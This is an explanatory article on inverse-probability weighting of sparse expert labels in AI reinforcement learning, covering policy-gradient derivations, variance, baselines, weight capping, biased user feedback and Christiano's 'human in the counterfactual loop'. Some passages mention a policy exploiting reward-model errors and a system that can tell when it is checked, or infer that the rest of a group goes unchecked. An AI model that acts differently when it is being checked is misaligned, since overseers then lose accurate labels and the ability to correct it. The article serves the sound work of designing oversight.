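# Inverse-probability weighting of sparse oversight labels in AI training

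## How can a few checked episodes stand in for all of them?

Inverse-probability weighting is a statistical method for estimating an average over a whole collection from measurements of only some of its members. The statistician picks members at random and divides each measured value by the probability of picking that member. Survey statisticians worked this out in the middle of the twentieth century. An AI developer who cannot pay experts to judge everything a system does during training can pay them to judge a random few attempts, weight those judgements in the same way, and still get a training signal that is right on average, although the signal gets noisier as the checks get rarer.

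### Episodes, labels and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or program grades the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a game of chess, an answer to a medical question, or an afternoon's work on a software bug. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

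Here the reward comes from a label $R$, an expensive judgement of the episode that the developer trusts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the difficulty for medical AI. Deciding whether a clinical summary is adequate takes domain expertise, and expert review is slow and expensive, while a second language model can rate the same summary for almost nothing. Training usually needs far more episodes than evaluation does. At ten minutes each, reviewing one million episodes would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one expert.

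Developers usually address this with a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers, the network assigns each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts these numbers so that $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$ matches the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2. The trained network can grade every episode, but its grades are only estimates of the labels, and a policy trained hard against them can learn to exploit their errors. Inverse-probability weighting instead uses the trusted labels directly in the training signal, although there are few of them.

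To see where a label enters, it helps to have the training signal written out. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity the developer wants to raise, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the current policy produces that episode. The developer needs the gradient of $J$, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. Differentiating the sum gives $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, which is no use as it stands. Nobody can run through every possible answer, and the expression is not an average over the answers the model actually writes. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ fixes that:

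$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and a developer can estimate it by sampling. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, written $S$ below, lists the change to each parameter that would make the episode more likely. For a language model, $S$ is a sum over tokens, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The environment's parts of $p_\theta$, such as which user sends which prompt, drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. Averaging $R \times S$ over a batch of sampled episodes gives the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams introduced in 1992.

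The average of $S$ under the policy is zero, because the probabilities of all episodes always sum to one. A developer can therefore subtract any constant, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the expected gradient. If the baseline is near the average reward, training makes better-than-usual episodes more likely and worse ones less likely.

Every term in the average contains $R$. If experts label one episode in twenty, the developer cannot compute the other nineteen terms.

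### One over the chance of selection

*A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) dealt with the same gap in surveys. It presented a general technique for samples in which some members of the population were more likely to be selected than others. Suppose a statistics office surveys one in 200 corner shops and one in two supermarket chains. Each sampled shop stands for 200 shops and each sampled chain for two chains, so to estimate total retail employment, the office multiplies each sampled shop's staff by 200 and each sampled chain's staff by 2, then adds the results.

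Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, derive the weight by requiring the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated draws of the sample. Let the estimate of a total be $\sum_i w_i Y_i$, where $Y_i$ is the value for member $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is zero for anyone outside the sample. The estimate is unbiased if every weight averages 1. Member $i$ has weight $w_i$ if sampled, which happens with probability $\pi_i$, and weight 0 otherwise. Its average weight is therefore $\pi_i w_i + (1-\pi_i)\times 0$, which equals 1 only when $w_i = 1/\pi_i$.

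The derivation treats the values $Y_i$ as fixed and only the selection as random. The office therefore needs to know only the probability with which it selects each shop, not how employment varies among shops.

Machine learning took the idea up for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which training examples are worth labelling. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) describe one such procedure in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. For each example it receives, the algorithm computes a probability from that example and everything it has received before. It requests the label with that probability, and stores each labelled example with a weight of one over the probability. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains the effect in terms of frequencies. If examples of kind $x$ turn up with frequency $P(x)$ and the algorithm labels them with probability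 $s(x)$, they appear in the labelled set in proportion to $P(x)\,s(x)$. Weighting by $1/s(x)$ restores $P(x)$. The correction is exact because the algorithm sets $s(x)$ itself, so the bias in its selection is known precisely.

### The same weight inside a policy gradient

Let $I$ equal 1 if the developer checks an episode and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the checking probability, which may differ from one episode to the next. Replace each term $R \times S$ in the policy gradient by

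$$\frac{I}{p}\,R\,S$$

The weighted term is the ordinary term multiplied by $1/p$ if the episode was checked, where $p$ is the probability of checking it, and zero otherwise. Missing labels are therefore never needed.

The proof that nothing changes on average takes two steps. Hold one episode fixed, together with the label an expert would give it. $R$, $S$ and $p$ are now plain numbers, and only the coin $I$ is random:

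$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{I}{p}\,R\,S\;\Big|\;\tau,R\Big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[I\mid\tau,R]}{p}\,R\,S=\frac{p}{p}\,R\,S=R\,S$$

That is exactly what the episode would have contributed under full labelling. Then average over the episodes the policy produces:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{I}{p}\,R\,S\Big]=\mathbb{E}[R\,S]=\nabla_\theta J$$

The first step uses the argument in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), which applies to any function of an example and its label. The argument also holds for reinforcement learning because it treats each episode separately, regardless of where the episodes come from. The developer adds up the weighted terms and divides by the total number of episodes, checked or not.

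$p$ can depend on the prompt, the finished answer, the verdict of a filter that takes little compute, or the results of earlier checks, as long as the developer sets $p$ before anyone sees the label. The training code treats $p$ as a constant when it computes gradients, even if $p$ depends on the answer, because $S$ already accounts for how a change in the policy changes the mix of episodes.

The most similar published estimator comes from work on recommendation systems. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that learn from old logs in which the reward is often missing. An online shop, for instance, may learn only weeks later whether a recommendation led to a purchase. The paper's estimator divides each observed reward by its probability of being observed, then multiplies by the ratio of the new policy's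 probability for the action to the old policy's, since the logs came from the old policy. When a policy trains on its own fresh episodes, that ratio is 1 and the formula becomes the one above. Takehi and colleagues call the estimator unbiased but often very noisy, because it ignores all the data from cases where the reward is missing.

If $p$ is the same for every episode, the weight matters little, because the unweighted average already points in the right direction. It is only too short by a factor of $p$, which a larger learning rate would correct. The weights become essential when checking rates differ, and a developer with a small budget has good reason to vary them.

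### A worked example with flagged episodes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 episodes, and a cheap filter flags 100 of them as suspicious. If experts scored every episode from 0 to 1, the flagged ones would average 0.4 and the other 900 would average 0.9, for a true mean of 0.85. The developer can afford about 95 expert labels, so it checks each flagged episode with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 5%.

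| | Flagged | Not flagged | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| True mean label | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Checking probability | 50% | 5% | |
| Expected number of labels | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Expected sum of labels | 20 | 40.5 | 60.5 |
| Weight | 2 | 20 | |
| Expected weighted sum | 40 | 810 | 850 |

The plain average of the labels is about 60.5/95, or 0.64. Flagged episodes pull it down because they supply more than half the labels despite being only a tenth of the total. The weighted sum divided by 1,000 is 0.85. Any single draw of checks would give a result close to 0.85 rather than exactly 0.85.

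Omitting the weights distorts training as well as the average. Suppose the filter reacts to a certain style of answer, and the policy can learn to use that style more or less often. Without weights, an episode's expected contribution is $p \times R \times S$, so the developer is in effect training on the reward $pR$. This averages 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for flagged episodes and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the others. Training therefore pushes the policy toward the suspicious style, only because the developer checks it more often.

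Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 from every label first changes the two figures to −0.225 and +0.0025. This reverses the direction of learning, even though a constant should make no difference on average. With the weights, the unflagged style leads by 0.5 whatever the constant is.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof divides by $p$, so $p$ must be above zero for every episode the policy might produce. If the developer stops checking unflagged episodes altogether, those 900 episodes contribute nothing in any draw. The estimate settles at 40/1,000, or 0.04, and more labels on flagged episodes will not change it. In training, every unflagged episode counts as if its reward were zero. Montaquila and Kalton require a positive probability for every member of a population. *UPAL* (2011), an active-learning method that favours examples with uncertain labels, needs the same condition for its unbiasedness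 theorem. A rate of one in a thousand satisfies it. Checking a group every time is also harmless, since the weight is then 1, and business surveys often include all of the largest firms.

Zero probabilities can also arise by accident. Survey statisticians call it noncoverage when the list they sample from omits part of the population, and correcting it requires information from outside the survey. An episode log that drops crashed or timed-out runs would have the same problem.

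The developer must also know $p$. Suppose the reviewers are overworked and randomly skip one in five of the unflagged episodes sent to them. The true checking rate is now 4%, but the code still applies a weight of 20. About 36 labels arrive instead of the planned 45. They sum to 32.4, which the code multiplies by 20 to get 648, and the estimate falls from 0.85 to 0.688. In general, the error multiplies a group's contribution by the true probability divided by the assumed one. The mistake is fairly easy to catch, because the shortfall in labels becomes obvious over many batches, and easy to fix by changing the weight to 25. Survey offices do much the same when some people don't answer, raising the weights of similar people who did.

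The hardest requirement to verify is that the check be independent of the label, given the information that determined $p$. Treat labels as good (1) or bad (0), so that the 900 unflagged episodes contain 810 good and 90 bad ones. Suppose the reviewers have some discretion and tend to choose work that looks wrong, so they check 14% of the bad episodes and 4% of the good ones. This gives 12.6 bad labels and 32.4 good ones, for the planned total of 45. The weighted estimate is again 0.688, but this time an audit of the counts would find nothing wrong.

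Takehi and colleagues assume independence in their model of the data, where the chance of seeing a reward depends only on the context in which the policy acted. A developer who controls the checks can enforce it by picking episodes with a random number generator and having reviewers label every one picked, including the tedious ones. Even then, each label has to be the one the episode would have earned unchecked, and it may not be if the system can tell when it is being checked.

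Weighting estimates the average label the experts would have given if they had judged every episode. It doesn't correct the labels, so any errors the experts consistently make remain in the estimate.

### When users decide what gets a label

Kim points out that in an ordinary missing-data problem, the analyst has to model each person's chance of responding, and that a weighted analysis is only as good as that model. In Kim's design, the investigator decides which outputs the human experts will rate, so each output's probability of being rated is known and doesn't have to be modeled.

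Users choose whether to give most of the feedback on deployed chatbots, so no one sets the probability that a pleased user will respond. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on data from Meta AI's chatbot, where users could press and hold on a response and pick a "Love" reaction. Responses with the reaction were labelled 1 and those without it 0. The reward model also picked up a bias against safe behaviour. Filtering the data barely reduced this bias, and the developers relied on a separate safety reward to limit it.

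Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to test how far off inverse-probability weighting can be when users' satisfaction affects whether they leave feedback. They took responses from a public dataset, sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and used GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. By that measure, 62.5% of responses were satisfactory. They then hid the scores and simulated users who sometimes left feedback. The base rate of feedback varied by topic. In most runs, dissatisfied users were also more likely to respond, by a factor that varied among topics up to a set maximum. The weighted estimate used each topic's observed response rate as its $p$.

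| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of the plain average (points) | Error after weighting (points) | Error of the model with assumptions about users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting removed nearly all of the error when response depended only on topic, but only about a third when response also depended on satisfaction. This is because every response within a topic gets the same weight, which corrects the balance among topics but not the surplus of unhappy users within each topic.

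A finer model of the response rate does not fix this, because the log lacks the necessary information. A topic with 1,000 interactions might get 25 thumbs up and 25 thumbs down. Perhaps half the responses were good and 5% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users reacted, or perhaps 80% were good and about 3% of satisfied users and 12.5% of dissatisfied ones reacted. Both explanations fit because each topic has only two counts but three unknowns, which are the share of good responses and the two response rates.

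Morandi and Viswanathan addressed this problem by assuming that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. Those assumptions produced the last column of the table. They help a great deal when dissatisfied users do respond more, but make the estimate worse when the response rates are equal. In that case, plain weighting was off by 0.2 points and the more elaborate model by 12.5.

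Clicks and copies are harder still to use, because they don't show even which episodes a user judged. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies a response when the user both likes it and is inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed. A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have liked it and not acted. In the terms used above, the log does not record $I$. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each combination of liking and inclination to act for every response, and trains the reward model on those estimates.

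Researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known preferences and simulated copying, and measured how much of the variation in true preference each reward model explained. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. A naive model that treated every uncopied response as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55%. Plain inverse-probability weighting, adapted to this kind of data, explained 6%, 15% and 59%, so it did worse than the uncorrected naive model on the first dataset.

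ImplicitRM's unbiasedness theorem relies on the strong assumption that the estimated probabilities equal the true ones. Copying logs show only how often users copy a given kind of response, which is the chance that they like it times the chance that they copy it if they do. A copy rate of 20% could mean that everyone likes the response and 20% copy it, or that 20% like it and all of them copy it. The log can't distinguish these cases, so ImplicitRM uses the structure of its model to do so.

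Estimated probabilities can still be useful. Users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about, so *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, reweights the data using an estimate of each response's chance of attracting feedback. It also corrects for mistaken feedback. With both corrections, the paper reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks, WildGuardMix and HarmBench. These results are evidence that the corrections helped on particular data, whereas a developer who runs the lottery has a proof that holds for any data.

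The two kinds of feedback can also be used together. In the topic with 25 thumbs up and 25 thumbs down, forty randomly chosen expert checks would usually be enough to tell whether quality is 50% or 80%, and therefore which explanation of the users' behavior is correct.

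## How much noise does rare checking add?

When a developer checks 1% of episodes, 99 in every 100 contribute nothing and the other contributes 100 times its label, so the average for any one batch can be far from the true average. The noise depends on the size of the labels as well as the checking probability, so a developer can remove much of it by subtracting a constant from each label before weighting it.

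### The variance of a weighted label

Suppose every episode has the same checking probability $p$. The variance of the weighted label $IR/p$ is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The mean is $\mathbb{E}[R]$. Because $I$ is always 0 or 1, $I^2=I$, and the mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{I R^2}{p^2}\Big]=\frac{p\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{p^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{p}$$

Subtracting $(\mathbb{E}[R])^2$ and rearranging gives

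$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{IR}{p}\Big)=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathbb{E}[R^2]\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)$$

The first term is the noise that comes from some episodes being better than others, which would remain even if experts labelled everything. The second is the noise added by leaving episodes unchecked. It is zero at $p=1$ and grows roughly as $1/p$ as $p$ falls. It depends on the average squared label rather than on how much the labels differ. Even if every episode earned a label of exactly 1, so that there was nothing to learn from checking, the weighted label would still jump between 0 and 100 at $p=1\%$.

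Subtracting a baseline $b$ fixes this. The developer weights only the difference between the label and $b$, then adds $b$ back:

$$b+\frac{I}{p}(R-b)$$

The mean is still $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and the same calculation gives a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)$$

This is smallest when $b$ equals the mean label, and the whole expression then reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(R)/p$.

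If labels are pass/fail, scored 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.8, then $R^2=R$, so $\mathbb{E}[R^2]=0.8$ and the variance with full labelling is $\mathrm{Var}(R)=0.8\times0.2=0.16$. With plain weighting at $p=1\%$, the variance is 0.16 + 0.8 × 99 = 79.36. With $b=0.8$, it is 0.16 + 0.16 × 99 = 16.0. The guess doesn't have to be exact, as $b=0.7$ gives 16.99. However, the developer must choose $b$ without using the labels it will be subtracted from, for instance by taking the average from earlier batches.

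### From labels to gradients

In the policy gradient, where each label multiplies $S$, the weighted term with a baseline is $\frac{I}{p}(R-b)S$. There is no need to add anything back, because $S$ averages zero. Adding up the variances of all the parameters gives

$$\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $S$. At a 1% checking rate, the subtracted term is at most a hundredth of the first.

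If the size of $S$ is unrelated to the reward, the pass/fail example applies almost unchanged. Going from full labelling to 1% multiplies the gradient's variance by at least 100, whatever the baseline. Leaving out the baseline multiplies the variance by about another factor of 5, since $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ is 0.8 and $\mathbb{E}[(R-0.8)^2]$ is 0.16.

The code has to subtract the baseline from the reward before applying the weights. If it instead computes $IR/p$ for every episode, with zeros for the unchecked ones, and then subtracts 0.8 from all of them, the average gradient stays the same, but each unchecked episode now makes the policy's actions less likely, and each checked pass makes them more likely with a multiplier of 99.2. The variance stays near 79.36, and subtracting a different constant at that point would not lower it.

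The mean reward is not quite the best baseline when the size of $S$ varies. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, set the derivative of the variance to zero and get

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2R]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2]}$$

This is an average of rewards in which episodes with larger gradients count for more. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average. Random checking at a constant rate $p$ doesn't change $b^*$, because it multiplies the quantity being minimised by $1/p$ for every $b$.

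Computing $\lVert S\rVert^2$ for each episode takes a lot of work, so Hao and colleagues approximate it by the length of the answer. Suppose passing answers average 1,000 tokens and failing ones 3,000. The length-weighted baseline is then 800/1,400, or about 0.57, and gives about 18% less variance than $b=0.8$, a modest gain compared with that from having a baseline at all. Hao and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems with every answer graded automatically. Compared with a standard method that subtracts the plain average, their baseline raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 67.96% to 68.50% and lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.21% to 50.00%.

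### Noise per episode and noise per label

A hundredfold increase in variance sounds ruinous, but it is an increase per episode, and the developer has also bought only a hundredth of the labels. With $N$ episodes and about $n=Np$ labels, the variance of the average reward with $b$ at the mean is

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{p}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{n}$$

$N$ no longer appears in the formula. The following table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance of the average) in percentage points for the pass/fail example at several budgets.

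| Episodes | Labels | Baseline | Variance per episode | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | any | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | about 1,000 | none | 79.36 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | about 1,000 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | any | 0.16 | 1.3 |

The last two rows have the same error. The other 99,000 episodes in the third row added nothing to the estimate, and without a baseline the developer would have done better to generate 1,000 episodes and label them all. Kim's formula for how many human reviews an evaluation needs gives the same result. If the AI judge's ratings are uncorrelated with the experts', adding more items that only the judge has rated does not reduce the number of expert reviews needed.

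In training, a constant weight only rescales the update, so a model trained with plain weighting learns no more than one trained on the labelled episodes alone. Generating more episodes than the experts can label therefore wastes resources, unless the developer has some guess at the extra episodes' labels or some reason to check certain kinds more often than others.

### What the noise costs in training steps

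*Beyond variance reduction*, a 2020 study of baselines, describes gradient variance as a penalty on the speed of optimisation. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves a bound that shows how large the penalty can be. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters by a step size $\alpha$ times a noisy gradient. The bound applies under these conditions:

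- The gradient estimates are unbiased.
- The expected reward has an upper limit.
- Its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move.
- The variance of the gradient estimate never exceeds a constant $c$.
- The step size is at most $1/L$.

If training starts $\Delta$ below the upper limit and takes $T$ steps of constant size, then at the best of those steps

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha T}+cL\alpha$$

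The first term falls as training goes on. The second comes from the noise and falls only if the steps get smaller. Choosing $\alpha$ to balance them, and asking for a gradient of size $\epsilon$ or less, gives

$$T=\frac{8\Delta L c}{\epsilon^4}$$

The number of steps in the bound is proportional to the variance. With 100 times the variance, the developer needs 100 times as many steps, each a hundredth of the size, or the same number of steps with batches 100 times larger. Either way, the total number of labels is the same as under full labelling.

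That calculation assumes noise is what limits training. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, give the step count in a form that also covers the quieter case. It grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\Delta L}{\epsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each gradient estimate. Suppose that with full labels $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ is 0.01, because the batches are very large. Checking 1% of episodes raises it to 1, and the bracket goes from 1.01 to 2. Training takes twice as many steps with a hundredth of the labels at each, a saving of about 98%. If the ratio starts at 10 instead, the bracket goes from 11 to 1,001, and the saving is only 9%. Sparse checking at a constant rate therefore saves labels to the extent that full labelling was measuring each gradient more precisely than training needed.

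Arjevani and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid the $\sigma^2/\epsilon^4$ growth in the worst case if the only assumptions about its gradients are that they are unbiased and have bounded variance. Their worst case closely resembles rare checking. The useful part of the gradient appears with a small probability $p$, scaled up to be right on average, and is zero otherwise.

These results apply to stochastic gradients in general, and they limit the size of the gradient rather than the final reward. Policy gradients have structure that a better algorithm might exploit. Variance also may not be the right measure of harm for every method. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies the natural policy gradient, which scales each step by its effect on the policy's behaviour instead of on its parameters. With this method, the variance is unbounded with or without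 a baseline, but training can still converge to the best policy. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, which is another reason to use one when checks are rare. Without a baseline, a single checked pass at $p=1\%$ pushes the policy toward that answer with a multiplier of 100, even if nearly every answer passes. A baseline of $b=0.8$ reduces the multiplier to 20.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

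In a batch of 100,000 episodes checked at 1%, the number of labels typically differs from 1,000 by about 31, or 3%. Plain weighting changes the estimate by the same percentage, which moves an average of 0.8 by about 0.025. This accounts for all the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

The Hájek estimator removes that swing by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

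$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i I_iR_i/p_i}{\sum_i I_i/p_i}$$

When more labels arrive than expected, the numerator and denominator of the Hájek estimate grow together. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) illustrates this with ten units whose values are all 1. One unit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, and the other nine each have a 1 in 2 chance. If four of the nine are selected, the ordinary weighted estimate is 0.8. If the rare unit is selected as well, that estimate rises to about 10,000, while the Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases.

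*Collaborative Heterogeneous Causal Inference Beyond Meta-analysis* (2024) shows why with a line of algebra. If $w_i = I_i/p_i$ and $\mu$ is the true mean, the estimator's error is $\sum w_i(R_i-\mu)/\sum w_i$, and in a large sample the denominator is close to $N$. This error is nearly what the developer would get by subtracting the true mean as a baseline, but the developer doesn't need to know the true mean. In the pass/fail example, the variance per episode falls from 79.36 to about 16.

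At constant $p$, the Hájek estimator is the average of the labels. Replacing the planned rate in the weights with the fraction of episodes actually checked gives the same result. An estimated probability can work better than the true one, and Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021) found the same effect for a policy's actions in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*. If a policy picks two actions with equal probability and a batch happens to contain them in a 60:40 ratio, their method reweights the batch to 50:50. The method lowered the variance and sped up learning for REINFORCE, among other algorithms.

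*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) treats all these corrections as control variates. A control variate is a random quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the estimate, so subtracting its deviation from that average cancels some of the noise. Here, the control variate is the sum of the weights, whose average is $N$.

The ratio estimate has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the expected number of labels, and is zero when every unit has the same probability of being checked. The bias is largest when rarely checked episodes also have unusual labels. In the earlier example with 100 flagged and 900 unflagged episodes, the bias with pass/fail labels is about −0.0008, against a standard error of 0.04.

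The method does much less when applied directly to the policy gradient. Dividing $\sum w_iR_iS_i$ by $\sum w_i$ centres the product $RS$ on its own mean, which is the true gradient, but leaves $R$ uncentred, so the large rewards remain. A developer can get the benefit by using the Hájek average as the baseline $b$ and subtracting $b$ from each label before multiplying by $S$. If $b$ comes from the same $n$ labels at constant $p$, the gradient is on average $1-1/n$ times its true size, because part of each label is subtracted from itself. Leaving each episode's own label out of its baseline avoids this shrinkage. If the label is included and is the only one in the batch, the gradient is zero.

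### Checking a fixed number

The developer can also keep the number of labels from varying by fixing it in advance, drawing exactly $n$ of the $N$ episodes at random and using the weight $N/n$. Every episode has probability $n/N$ of being drawn, so the method introduces no bias. For the average reward, it gives the same variance as the best constant baseline. For the gradient, it has the same limitation as dividing by the sum of the weights, and the developer still needs to subtract $b$.

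Drawing a fixed number of episodes from each batch is useful in practice when batches are small. If a developer instead flips a 1% coin for each of 256 episodes, about 7.6% of batches will get no label. Flipping again for the empty batches would raise the true checking probability to 1.08%, so the correct weight would fall from 100 to about 92. Drawing three episodes from every batch avoids this problem because no batch is left empty.

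The checks are no longer independent, since picking one episode makes each of the others slightly less likely to be picked. Zhao also describes a design that limits this dependence by splitting the population into equal groups and picking one member of each. For example, a developer could check one episode in each successive hundred. The developer should keep the pick hidden until the group is finished, because a system that could tell the check had already happened could also tell that the rest of the group would go unchecked.

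### Capping the weights

A developer can also limit each weight to some maximum $M$. At constant $p$ this does nothing useful, since it shrinks every weight equally and has the same effect as a lower learning rate. It matters when checking rates differ. An episode with $1/p>M$ then contributes $pM$ times its label on average instead of the full label, so the bias in its contribution is

$$-(1-pM)R$$

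In the flagged-episode example, capping the unflagged episodes' weight of 20 at 10 halves their contribution and lowers the average estimate from 0.85 to 0.445. Subtracting a baseline $b$ first greatly reduces this bias, because the cap then shrinks the contribution of $R-b$ instead of $R$. With $b=0.85$, the capped estimate averages 0.8275.

Capping is arguably a good trade for a single batch, because it lowers the standard error from about 0.040 to 0.021 and the typical total error, including bias, from 0.040 to 0.031. Over 100 batches, the uncapped estimate is more accurate. Its standard error falls to 0.004, while the capped estimate is still 0.0225 too low on average. In training, this persistent error gives the policy too little credit or blame for the episodes that the developer checks least.

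Raising the smallest checking probabilities limits the weights without adding bias. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text annotation, tested a scheme that picks texts for human labelling in proportion to a model's predicted error, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in for stability. If a developer assigns a tenth of the label budget uniformly at random, no weight can exceed ten times its value under uniform checking.

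### Small probabilities in recent evaluation work

Statisticians and AI evaluators agree that weighting produces noisy estimates when probabilities are small. Zhao adds that unequal probabilities can cause problems by themselves, and gives the example of a Swiss environmental survey in which no region had a particularly low chance of selection.

One way to monitor this is the effective sample size, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends showing on dashboards next to the estimate. For weights $a_i$ it is

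$$\frac{(\sum_i a_i)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

In the flagged-episode example, about 50 labels have a weight of 2 and 45 have a weight of 20, so the 95 labels have an effective sample size of roughly 55 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size also shows when a few heavily weighted violations dominate an estimate, but it does not reveal a missing baseline. When $p$ is constant, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the full number of labels even when plain weighting has five times the variance it should.

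The worst published results for weighting in AI evaluation come from Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tried to estimate average ratings for one population of raters and conversations using ratings from another, with some ratings missing. In a simulation built from the PRISM dataset, with ratings from 1 to 100, the weighted estimate was off by 25.5 points on average and the unweighted average by 1.3. On fully synthetic data, weighting did better, with an error of 0.48 against 0.73 for the unweighted average.

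Guerdan and colleagues note that weighting has high variance at small probabilities, but random noise is probably not the main cause of the 25-point error. The method's 95% confidence intervals on PRISM were only 2.6 points wide and never contained the true value, which suggests a consistent error in the weights. These weights came from models trained on text embeddings rather than from checking probabilities that a developer sets, and they had to correct for differences between the two populations as well as for missing ratings.

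## What did the proposals for semi-supervised reinforcement learning ask for?

Episodes that nobody checks add nothing to training under plain weighting at a constant rate. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, asked machine learning researchers for algorithms that could learn from those episodes too. He came to this problem by asking how people could supervise a system that makes far more decisions than they have time to review.

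### The human in the counterfactual loop

Suppose a system buys and sells assets. If a person has to approve every trade, the system can trade only as fast as that person can read. If it follows a fixed rule, such as buying whatever it expects to be worth more tomorrow, it may buy something that a court is about to freeze or that the system's owner would find unethical.

Christiano's alternative was a "human in the counterfactual loop". Each time the system needs a judgement, it flips a coin with a tiny chance of heads, such as 0.001%. It sends the details to a person and records the answer only if the coin lands heads. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

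If people judge 0.001% of decisions, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs only about ten human judgments a day. Those judgments can also arrive long after the decisions, so a person can spend hours evaluating a decision that the system had to make in milliseconds. The judge could also be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a democracy.

Predicting what someone would have said sounds like guesswork about events that never happened. The coin turns it into an ordinary prediction problem. If the system cannot foresee the coin, the decisions that come up heads are a random sample of all decisions, and

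$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau,\,I=1]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau]$$

where $I=1$ means that someone checked episode $\tau$. The rare consultations therefore supply fair training examples for the predictor and a fair test of it. This is the same independence between check and label that inverse-probability weighting needs.

Christiano gave two reasons for not lowering the rate of review to zero. Reviewers who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs examples. The number it needs depends on what it has already learned. For example, someone who has heard a supervisor ask for care with the boxes can predict how the supervisor would react to a plan that involves dropping them.

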